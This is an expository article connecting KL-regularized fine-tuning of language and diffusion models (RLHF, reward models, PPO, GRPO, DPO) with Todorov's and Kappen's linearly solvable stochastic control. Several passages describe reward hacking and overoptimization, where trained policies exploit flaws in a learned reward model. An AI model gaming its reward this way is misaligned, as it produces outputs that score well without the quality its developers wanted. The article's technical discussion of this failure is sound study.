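# KL-Regularized Stochastic Control and the Fine-Tuning of Language and Diffusion Models

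## Fine-tuning against a reward with a KL penalty

KL-regularized fine-tuning trains a generative model further so that its outputs score higher on some measure of quality while staying close to what the model produced before. Training maximizes the score, or reward, minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's new output distribution is from its original one. The method is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns text predictors into assistants, but researchers also use it on image generators.

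Control theorists had studied the same mathematical problem for other reasons. Stochastic control is the theory of steering a partly random system at the least cost. If the cost of steering is a KL divergence, a change of variable makes the equation for the best controller linear, and its solution has an exact formula. Fine-tuning fits this pattern closely enough that the formula yields predictions about trained models.

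### Generation as a series of steps

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward, the text so far is called the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule that gives a probability to each action in each state.

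The translation is exact, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, explain. Appending a given token to a given text has only one possible result, so all the randomness sits in the policy and none in its surroundings. The log-probability of a whole response is also just a sum over its tokens. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi$ for the policy,

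$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A diffusion model instead starts from an array of random noise. A neural network trained to remove noise estimates a slightly cleaner array, and the sampler moves a small way toward it, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until an image remains. The state is the current array together with the step number, and the action is the next array, which the sampler draws from a Gaussian distribution centered on the network's estimate. In a flow model, the network outputs a velocity, and the usual sampler follows it without adding noise, so the starting noise determines the final image. Fine-tuning methods that need a random policy therefore put noise back into the sampler. For both text and images, the reward usually comes only when the output is finished.

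### Rewards from comparisons and rewards from checks

Nobody has a formula for the quality of a summary or a conversation, so developers estimate it from human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four responses, because people in early trials had struggled to give consistent absolute scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare two responses at a time, which is now the common practice.

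A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is typically a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response. To fit it, one needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which only the difference between two scores counts:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

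Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

Comparisons do not fully determine the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary. Zhao also gives the example of a rater who prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label records the preference but not how much the rater valued caution relative to brevity, which the reward model has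 to learn from other examples. The labels are also noisy. In the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons.

A fitted score of this kind, which training optimizes, is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure. Because the true reward is expensive to measure, experiments often use a larger "gold" reward model in its place.

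When a task's answers can be checked, the check can replace a learned reward model. For mathematics problems with known answers, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 if the final answer extracted from the response is correct and 0 otherwise. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, uses +1 and −1, and cites reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a learned scorer, as the reason to avoid a reward model. These verifiable rewards are much harder to exploit, though a response with faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer. Open-ended quality has no deterministic verifier, so *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, keeps a stage of RL against a learned reward model for it.

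### Measuring departure from the reference model

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, A and B. The reference model, a frozen model that usually dates from just before the reward training, gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Training moves the policy to 50% each. Then

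$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37 nats, so the order matters. Fine-tuning puts the policy first and the reference model second, which machine-learning papers call the reverse KL. The average then runs over the policy's outputs, which makes the divergence convenient to estimate. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes doing this by sampling from the policy and comparing the log-probabilities that the two models give to each sample.

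The choice of direction also determines which changes are penalized most. If the policy in the example never gave reply B, the divergence would be only 0.11 nats, but if it always gave B, the divergence would be 2.3 nats. The penalty is therefore small for dropping a reply that the reference model rarely gives, and large for always giving it. The penalty is infinite if the policy assigns any probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference model. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a particular long response can be extremely small.

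The KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response because log-probabilities do. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token is hardly noticeable at any one word, but it comes to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

### The objective and the algorithms

Putting the pieces together, fine-tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

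The coefficient $\beta > 0$ is the regularization strength, the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. In the example, suppose reply B earns a reward of 1 and reply A earns 0. Moving to equal odds raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is about 0.26, which leaves 0.24, so the move is better than staying at 0.1. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is 0.51, more than the whole expected reward, so the move is worse than not moving, although a smaller move would still help.

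Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ affects which policy is best, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model to mean zero and variance one on the reference model's samples, partly to keep its scale consistent across training.

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, so *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls KL regularization a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimum. Adding the penalty makes the optimum the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$.

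Shen and colleagues describe the per-token version of the objective that RLHF code commonly uses. Each token receives a penalty of $\beta$ times the log ratio of the policy's probability for it to the reference model's, and the final token also receives the reward for the whole response. This has the form of a control problem, with a penalty for steering at each step and a reward at the end.

Three algorithms are common in this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, uses a second network to estimate how much better than expected each token turned out, and updates the policy, using clipping to limit the size of each step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each response with the others in a group of responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference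 pairs with a supervised loss that raises the policy's odds of the preferred response relative to the reference model's odds. It needs neither sampling nor a separate reward model.

The clipping in PPO and GRPO compares the policy with a recent version of itself, whereas the KL penalty compares it with a fixed reference model. Clipping alone therefore doesn't prevent many small updates from moving the policy far from the reference model.

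### Where the penalty came from

Jaques, Gu and colleagues used this penalty before chat assistants existed, in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They started from a neural network that predicted the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, so they rewarded it for following rules of music theory. They did not think such rules could capture everything that makes a melody good, so they also kept a frozen copy of the original network as a "prior policy" and penalized departures from it. They called this KL control, a name from the control-theory papers of Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and their coauthors. Their objective divides the reward by a constant $c$ and leaves the KL term unscaled, which is equivalent to the formula above with $\beta = c$. Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing than those of the original network. In a second application, generating drug-like molecules as strings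 of text, a higher share of the strings described valid molecules.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied the idea to conversation and warned that trivial exploitation of an imperfect reward can make a dialog model worse. Ziegler and colleagues cited both papers when they fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 using the penalty and a reward model fitted to human choices. Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method at a larger scale to summarizing Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large with supervised training only. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL term stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs similar to those the reward model could score reliably.

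Most RLHF implementations still used the KL penalty in 2026, according to Lambert. Practice varies more when training on verifiable rewards. *DAPO* and *Olmo 3* (2025) drop the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) also drops it, because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it but varies its strength by domain, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

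### Three questions for the control view

The true reward can fall while the proxy reward is still rising, which practitioners call overoptimization. Lambert lists its symptoms as repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers. The usual explanation is that the policy has left the region where the reward model is accurate. This is plausible, but it does not establish how many nats of divergence the fall requires, or why a penalty should prevent the fall rather than merely delay it.

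Besides providing a starting point, the reference model can in effect supply much of the task definition. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged only whether a continuation was positive or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Developers mostly choose the size of $\beta$ by trial. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ automatically during training to hit a target divergence, such as 8 nats. Raising $\beta$ may not reduce reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all showed much the same reward hacking when a stronger judge scored them. A useful theory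 of $\beta$ has to cover both the benefits of a larger value and the cases where there are none.

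## Control problems that become linear

Most stochastic control problems have no formula for their solution, so engineers have to approximate it numerically. Problems in which the cost of control is a KL divergence are an exception. Hilbert Kappen showed this for continuous time in 2005, and Emanuel Todorov independently showed it for discrete time in 2006.

### The minimum in the Bellman equation

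At each step of a control problem, a controller observes the state $x$, picks an action $u$ and incurs a cost $\ell(x,u)$. The system then moves at random to a new state $x'$, with probability $p(x' \mid x,u)$. The controller aims to minimize the expected total cost by the time the process ends. Picking the lowest-cost action at every step doesn't achieve this, because that action can lead to states where later costs are high. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with time, so checking them all is infeasible.

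The standard remedy is the optimal cost-to-go $v(x)$, the expected total cost of starting at $x$ and acting as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v(x) = \min_u \Big\{ \ell(x,u) + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot\mid x,u)}\big[v(x')\big] \Big\}.$$

If $v$ were known, finding the best action would only require looking one step ahead. But $v$ and the best actions depend on each other. With the actions fixed, the equation would be a system of linear equations, one per state. The minimum makes the system nonlinear, because a change in $v$ can change which action is best. Policy iteration, a classic method, therefore solves the linear system for one policy, searches over the actions in every state for improvements, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

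### Choosing probabilities and paying for them

Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, got rid of the search by changing what an action is. The controller no longer picks from a list such as "left" and "right". It directly sets $u(x' \mid x)$, the probability of each next state. The system also has passive dynamics $p(x' \mid x)$, which describe how it moves when the controller does nothing, and the controller pays for departing from them:

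$$\ell(x,u) = q(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(u(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The state cost $q(x)$ can be any function. The only restriction is that the controller can't give positive probability to a move that is impossible under the passive dynamics, so it can't jump straight to the goal.

Todorov also describes the KL term as a price. Before each move, the controller offers to pay $\log(u/p)$ for whichever next state occurs. This amount is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for states it has made less likely, and the KL divergence is the expected payment.

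The simplest case is a coin toss, which *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) uses as a first example. Heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the passive coin is fair. Leaving the coin alone gives an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time reduces the state cost to zero but adds a KL divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which is worse than doing nothing. The best choice is a heads probability of 0.27, for a total cost of 0.38 (0.27 in expected state cost and 0.11 in KL divergence). The optimal controller leaves the coin random because removing the remaining randomness would increase the KL divergence by more than it would reduce the state cost.

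### Deriving the linear equation

The derivation in Todorov's supplementary notes to *Efficient computation of optimal actions* takes only a few lines. Putting the KL cost into the Bellman equation gives

$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim u}\Big[\log\frac{u(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)} + v(x')\Big].$$

Now define the desirability function $z(x) = \exp(-v(x))$, which is large where the cost-to-go is small. Since $v(x') = -\log z(x')$, the two terms in the brackets combine into one logarithm:

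$$v(x) = q(x) + \min_u \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim u}\Big[\log\frac{u(x'\mid x)}{p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')}\Big].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between $u$ and $p\cdot z$, except that $p \cdot z$ does not sum to one over the next states. Its sum is $G(x) = \sum_{x'} p(x'\mid x)z(x')$, the average desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing by $G$ and correcting for the division gives

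$$v(x) = q(x) - \log G(x) + \min_u \mathrm{KL}\Big(u(\cdot\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{p(\cdot\mid x)\,z(\cdot)}{G(x)}\Big).$$

Only the last term depends on $u$, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions agree. The optimal controller is therefore

$$u^*(x'\mid x) = \frac{p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')}{G(x)},$$

and the last term vanishes. What remains is $v(x) = q(x) - \log G(x)$, or, after changing sign and exponentiating,

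$$z(x) = \exp(-q(x))\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[z(x')\big].$$

The equation no longer contains a minimum, and it is linear in the unknown $z$. The average is over the passive dynamics, which don't depend on the controller. At terminal states $z$ is $\exp(-q)$, so we can find $z$ at the other states by solving one system of linear equations. Policy iteration solves a system of the same size for every policy it tries. For the coin, $z$ is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ for heads and 1 for tails, so the formula for $u^*$ gives heads a probability of $0.37/(0.37+1) = 0.27$.

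These formulas add one unit of cost per nat of KL divergence. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) restates them with rewards instead of costs and a variable weight $\beta$ on the divergence. If $R$ is the reward and $V$ is the optimal value, the desirability is $z(x) = \exp(V(x)/\beta)$, and the equation becomes $z(x) = \exp(R(x)/\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_p[z(x')]$. The optimal coin lands heads 12% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 38% of the time at $\beta = 2$.

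The coin involves no planning ahead, so consider a corridor of two rooms. Room 1 has an exit on its left that costs 2, and room 2 has an exit on its right that costs nothing. The passive dynamics are a walk that goes left or right with equal probability, and there are no other costs. The exits have desirabilities $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and 1, so

$$z_1 = \tfrac12 (0.135) + \tfrac12 z_2, \qquad z_2 = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 (1).$$

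The solution is $z_1 = 0.424$ and $z_2 = 0.712$. The optimal controller goes right with probability $0.5 \times 0.712/0.424 = 0.84$ in room 1 and 0.70 in room 2. It deviates more from the uncontrolled probability of 0.5 in room 1, where the high-cost exit is one step away. The cost-to-go from room 1 is $-\log 0.424 = 0.86$, compared with 1.33 for the uncontrolled walk.

### Averages over uncontrolled trajectories

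The right-hand side of the linear equation contains $z(x')$, which the same equation expresses through the state after that, and so on to the end. Substituting repeatedly gives

$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\exp\Big(-\sum_{t} q(x_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where the average is over trajectories that start at $x$ and follow the passive dynamics until they terminate. Physicists call an average of this type a path integral. It means that one can find the best possible cost of controlling a system by watching the system run without control. In the corridor, an uncontrolled walk from room 1 leaves by the left exit two times in three, and $\tfrac23(0.135) + \tfrac13(1)$ is again 0.424. If the only reward comes at the end, as it usually does in fine-tuning, $z$ is the passive average of $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$.

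Todorov's Z-learning uses the formula to learn $z$ from experience. After each observed move from $x$ to $x'$, it shifts the estimate of $z(x)$ a little toward $\exp(-q(x))\,z(x')$. On small grid worlds, Z-learning converged as fast as Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, and it was clearly faster on larger ones.

Whole trajectories have an equally simple description. Multiplying the optimal transition probabilities along a trajectory cancels every intermediate $z$, which leaves

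$$u^*(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid x_0) = \frac{1}{z(x_0)}\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=0}^{T} q(x_t)\Big)\,p(x_1,\dots,x_T\mid x_0).$$

The optimal controller reweights the passive trajectories, dividing a trajectory's relative probability by $e$ for each extra unit of cost. From room 1, the controlled walk leaves by the free exit 79% of the time, compared with 33% for the passive walk.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, obtained this result without the Bellman equation by optimizing over the distribution of whole trajectories at once. The expected total cost is then the KL divergence from the product of the passive distribution and $\exp(-\text{cost})$ to the chosen distribution. The optimal distribution is that product, normalized, and the optimal cost is minus the logarithm of the normalizing constant.

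The trajectory formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the passive dynamics as the prior, $\exp(-q(x))$ as the likelihood of an observation made in state $x$, and the optimally controlled distribution as the posterior. Computing the probable path of a hidden object from noisy sensor readings is the same calculation as computing optimal control with suitable state costs. In Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), $z(x)$ is proportional to the probability of all future observations given that the system is now at $x$.

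Rudolf Kalman had found a duality between control and estimation for linear systems half a century earlier, but attempts to extend it to nonlinear systems had failed. Todorov argued that they failed because Kalman's duality pairs the wrong quantities. It matches the curvature of the cost-to-go with the covariance of the estimate, but the exponential relation between costs and probabilities requires matching that curvature with the inverse covariance. The corrected duality covers nonlinear systems, but only for linearly solvable control problems. Todorov conjectured that other control problems may have no counterpart in estimation.

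### Combining solutions

Solutions of linear equations can be added. Take several problems with the same passive dynamics and the same costs along the way, which differ only in their final costs $f_k$, and suppose that their desirability functions $z_k$ are known. If a new problem has a final cost $f$ with

$$\exp(-f(x)) = \sum_k w_k \exp(-f_k(x)),$$

its desirability is $z(x) = \sum_k w_k z_k(x)$ in every state, with no new equation to solve. Todorov's *Compositionality of optimal control laws* (2009) shows that the controllers combine too:

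$$u^*(\cdot\mid x) = \sum_k m_k(x)\,u^*_k(\cdot\mid x), \qquad m_k(x) = \frac{w_k z_k(x)}{\sum_j w_j z_j(x)}.$$

The mixing weights depend on the state, and a component counts for more in states from which its own goal is easy to reach.

In the corridor, one component problem requires the walk to leave by the right exit and the other requires it to leave by the left. Their desirabilities in room 1 are 1/3 and 2/3. The desirability of the original problem is the first plus 0.135 times the second, which gives mixing weights of 0.79 and 0.21 in room 1. There, the right-exit controller always goes right and the left-exit controller does so with probability 0.25, so the mixture goes right with probability $0.79 + 0.21 \times 0.25 = 0.84$, as before. If the penalty for the left exit changes, only the factor 0.135 has to change.

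Esterhuysen and Jonsson extend this to any choice of terminal rewards. They use a matrix with one row for each nonterminal state and one column for each terminal state, and multiplying it by the exponentiated terminal rewards gives $z$. For the corridor, the entries are the four probabilities of leaving each room by each exit.

The rule mixes exponentiated costs, so it is useful for tasks such as "reach this target or that one". It does not solve the problem with final cost $f_1+f_2$, because $\exp(-f_1-f_2)$ is the product of $\exp(-f_1)$ and $\exp(-f_2)$, not a mixture of them.

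### Kappen's continuous-time version

In many physical problems the control is a force rather than a choice of probabilities. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, studied systems that drift, respond to a control and undergo random shocks. In Todorov's notation the dynamics and the cost per unit of time are

$$dx = a(x)\,dt + B(x)\,(u\,dt + \sigma\,d\omega), \qquad q(x) + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|u\|^2.$$

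Here $a$ is the drift, $B$ sets the directions in which the control $u$ acts, $\omega$ is Brownian motion (continuous random noise), and $\sigma$ is its strength.

To connect this to the discrete problem, we divide time into short steps of length $h$. Without control, the next state is approximately Gaussian with mean $x + h\,a(x)$ and covariance $h\sigma^2BB^{\mathsf T}$. The control shifts the mean by $hBu$ and does not change the covariance. The KL divergence between two Gaussians that differ only in their means is half the squared distance between the means, measured in units of the covariance. Here it equals $h\|u\|^2/2\sigma^2$, so the quadratic cost of control is a KL divergence. Girsanov's theorem extends the calculation to continuous paths.

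The discrete controller could also reshape the distribution, not just shift it, but this extra freedom gives no advantage for small $h$. The optimal transition is a very narrow Gaussian multiplied by a smooth function $z$, and to first order in $h$ this multiplication only moves the Gaussian's mean.

Over a short step the state cost is $hq(x)$, and the linear equation reads $\exp(hq(x))\,z(x) = \mathbb{E}_p[z(x')]$. Subtracting $z(x)$ from both sides, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ go to zero gives

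$$q\,z = a^{\mathsf T}\nabla z + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(BB^{\mathsf T}\nabla^2 z\big).$$

The right-hand side is the average rate at which $z$ changes under the passive dynamics. If the process stops at a fixed time instead of at a terminal state, the right-hand side also includes $\partial z/\partial t$. The equation is a linear form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation. The optimal control is $u^* = \sigma^2B^{\mathsf T}\nabla\log z$, which pushes the state toward higher desirability.

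Kappen started from the usual HJB equation, which is nonlinear because it contains the squared gradient of the cost-to-go $J$. Substituting $J = -\lambda\log\psi$, where $\psi$ is called the desirability, splits the noise term into two parts, one of which cancels the square if $\lambda$ has the right value. Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per nat of KL divergence, which fine-tuning papers call $\beta$. The substitution goes back to Schrödinger, and Wendell Fleming brought it into control theory in 1978. According to Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, it then remained a mathematical curiosity for decades, and nobody used it to solve control problems.

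Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (2005) illustrates how noise changes optimal control with a spider walking home from a bar. A sober spider should take the short route over a narrow bridge, but a drunk one should walk around the lake because a random stumble could send it off the bridge. Noise also affects when to decide. If a particle has to pass through one of two slits, the optimal control steers it between them at first and commits to one only when little time remains, because until then noise may carry the particle toward either slit without any control effort.

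### What linearity requires

Dvijotham and Todorov's key restriction is that the noise and the control must act in the same directions, so that the outcomes the controller can bring about are exactly those that could happen by chance, however improbably. A car with only an accelerator, on a road with sideways gusts of wind, doesn't meet this condition. In Kappen's notation the noise covariance must equal $\lambda BR^{-1}B^{\mathsf T}$, where the matrix $R$ sets the penalty on control in each direction. For discrete problems, Esterhuysen and Jonsson assume that for any reweighting of the passive transitions, some policy produces it. Deterministic environments, including text generation, always satisfy this assumption.

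The control cost must also be a KL divergence from the passive dynamics, or its quadratic equivalent. This cost is lower in directions where the system already fluctuates more, and control is impossible in directions without noise. Designers can partly offset this by scaling the state costs, which they can choose freely. The dynamics can be as nonlinear as they like. Dvijotham and Todorov found a wider class of problems that become linear, in which Rényi divergences, a generalization of KL, measure the cost of an adversary's moves.

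Finally, future costs must count in full. Reinforcement learning often multiplies the cost-to-go of the next state by a discount factor $\alpha < 1$. The same derivation then leads to

$$z(x) = \exp(-q(x))\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[z(x')^\alpha\big],$$

which is not linear. Todorov observed that iterating this equation still converged quickly, but path integrals and the composition rule depend on linearity. Problems with a fixed end time stay linear. So do problems that minimize the average cost per step, where $z$ becomes an eigenvector.

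### Todorov's numerical tests

Todorov's 2009 paper applies the method to two problems outside the linearly solvable class. The first is to find the shortest path from every node to a given destination in a 2003 map of internet routers, with 190,914 nodes and 609,066 links. The passive dynamics are a random walk on the links, and every step before the destination has cost $\rho$. As $\rho$ grows, the KL costs become negligible by comparison, and $v(x)/\rho$ approaches the length of the shortest path. Raising $\rho$ has the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

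At $\rho = 40$ every estimate was too high by less than one step, so rounding down gave the exact answer for every node. The computation was about five times faster than dynamic programming adapted to the same task, but this is weaker evidence than the accuracy, since the comparison did not include dedicated shortest-path algorithms. If $\rho$ is too large, $z$ rounds to zero at distant nodes, because it shrinks exponentially with distance. In repeated trials with random destinations, Todorov found a comfortable range of $\rho$ in which $z$ did not round to zero and rounding down still gave the exact answer.

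In the machine-repair problem, a machine has 100 levels of wear and tends to deteriorate, and at each of 50 time steps an operator chooses one of ten levels of spending on repairs. To make this problem linear, Todorov constructed passive dynamics and state costs under which each of the ten actions kept its original cost and transition probabilities. He then solved the linear problem and replaced each optimal action with the nearest of the ten. The resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the true optimum, while a random policy was 64% worse. This is a good result on a small problem, but Todorov had no bound on the error for other problems.

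Later in 2009, Todorov solved a model of arm movement with about 20 million states in under two minutes. This was possible because the noise can move the arm only a little in one time step, so each state leads to about 50 others and almost every entry of the transition matrix is zero.

### The cost of solving a linear equation

A linear system still has one unknown per state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 states for two variables and $10^{40}$ for twenty. Dvijotham and Todorov say the practical limit is millions of discrete states. Inference methods have the same problem. When Kappen and colleagues computed optimal controls for stacking blocks, exact inference needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for four blocks on six positions, but an approximate method handled 40 blocks on eight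 positions.

The path-integral formula avoids the grid, since it only requires simulating passive trajectories and averaging $\exp(-\text{cost})$. But if good outcomes are rare under the passive dynamics, a few trajectories dominate the average. Kappen tried this on a particle that had to pass through one of two slits in a wall. Most of the simulated trajectories hit the wall, and the error in the cost-to-go still reached about 6 with 100,000 trajectories. Sampling around the best noise-free paths, and correcting the weights for the change, reduced the error to about 0.1 with 100 trajectories per starting point.

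Importance sampling reweights samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another. Here the samples come from the passive system and the target is the optimally controlled one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting this takes about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampled one. If the divergence is 3 nats, about 20 trajectories are enough. At 10 nats it takes about 22,000, and at 20 nats nearly 500 million.

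In *Sampling Complexity of Path Integral Methods for Trajectory Optimization*, Yoon, Tao and colleagues (2022) derived a sufficient number of samples that grows exponentially with the expected cost of the simulated trajectories divided by $\lambda$. They therefore recommend stabilizing an unstable system with a simple controller before sampling from it. For linear systems with quadratic costs, *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) gives a bound on the number of samples that grows only logarithmically with the number of control inputs. The estimate still divides by the average weight, so it remains unreliable when nearly all trajectories have weights close to zero.

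The problem is worse over long horizons, because the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with time. Claeys, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Schrödinger Eigenfunction Method for Long-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control*, avoid this when the passive drift is the gradient of a potential. Far from the final time, the optimal control then depends almost entirely on a single function, which they approximate with a neural network. On several 20-dimensional problems, this cut the error in the control roughly tenfold compared with earlier solvers. They still need one of those solvers near the final time, where the final cost influences the control most.

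## Language-model fine-tuning as a linearly solvable problem

Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty is Todorov's control problem under different names. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, trace the objective back to Todorov's 2006 paper. The parts correspond as follows:

| Control problem | Language-model fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
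| Passive dynamics | The reference model's next-token probabilities |
| Control | The policy's next-token probabilities |
| Cost before the end | Zero |
| Final cost | $-r(x,y)/\beta$ |

The final cost has a minus sign because control problems minimize cost, and dividing by $\beta$ converts the reward into nats.

### Why the fit is exact

Todorov's controller sets the probability of every next state directly, which most systems don't allow. A motor command moves a robot arm but can't determine the random disturbance that comes with the movement. *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces* (2022) points out that full freedom over the transition probabilities would require a noncausal controller, one that responds to a disturbance before it happens.

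In text generation, choosing a distribution over next tokens also chooses a distribution over next states, because appending a token gives one definite new text and different tokens give different texts. Discounting would remove the linearity, but Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that work on language models often ignores discounting.

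The penalties agree as well. If $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, the divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Dividing the fine-tuning objective by $-\beta$ therefore gives exactly Todorov's total cost. This holds for a single response, where the model writes every token after the prompt.

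### From the next token to the whole response

Let $s$ be the text so far, $k$ a possible next token, and $sk$ the text with $k$ appended. A finished response has desirability $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. For unfinished text there is no cost to include, so the linear equation is just an average over the reference model's next token:

$$z(s) = \sum_k \pi_{\text{ref}}(k\mid s)\, z(sk).$$

Applying this repeatedly until the response ends gives

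$$z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\,\big|\, s\big].$$

So to estimate the desirability of a partial response, one can let the reference model finish it many times and average $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the results. The optimal next-token rule is

$$\pi^*(k\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(k\mid s)\,\frac{z(sk)}{z(s)},$$

which makes a token more likely if it raises the desirability and less likely if it lowers it. Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels every intermediate $z$ and leaves

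$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This is the tilted distribution, the reference distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalized. RLHF papers usually derive it in one step by treating the whole response as a single action. The token-by-token derivation also shows that, if $z$ were known, we could sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time without discarding any samples.

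$z$ is not known for any real model. Text never returns to an earlier state, so one backward pass from the finished responses would solve the linear system, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, which is too many to compute over. RL training therefore has to approximate the optimum.

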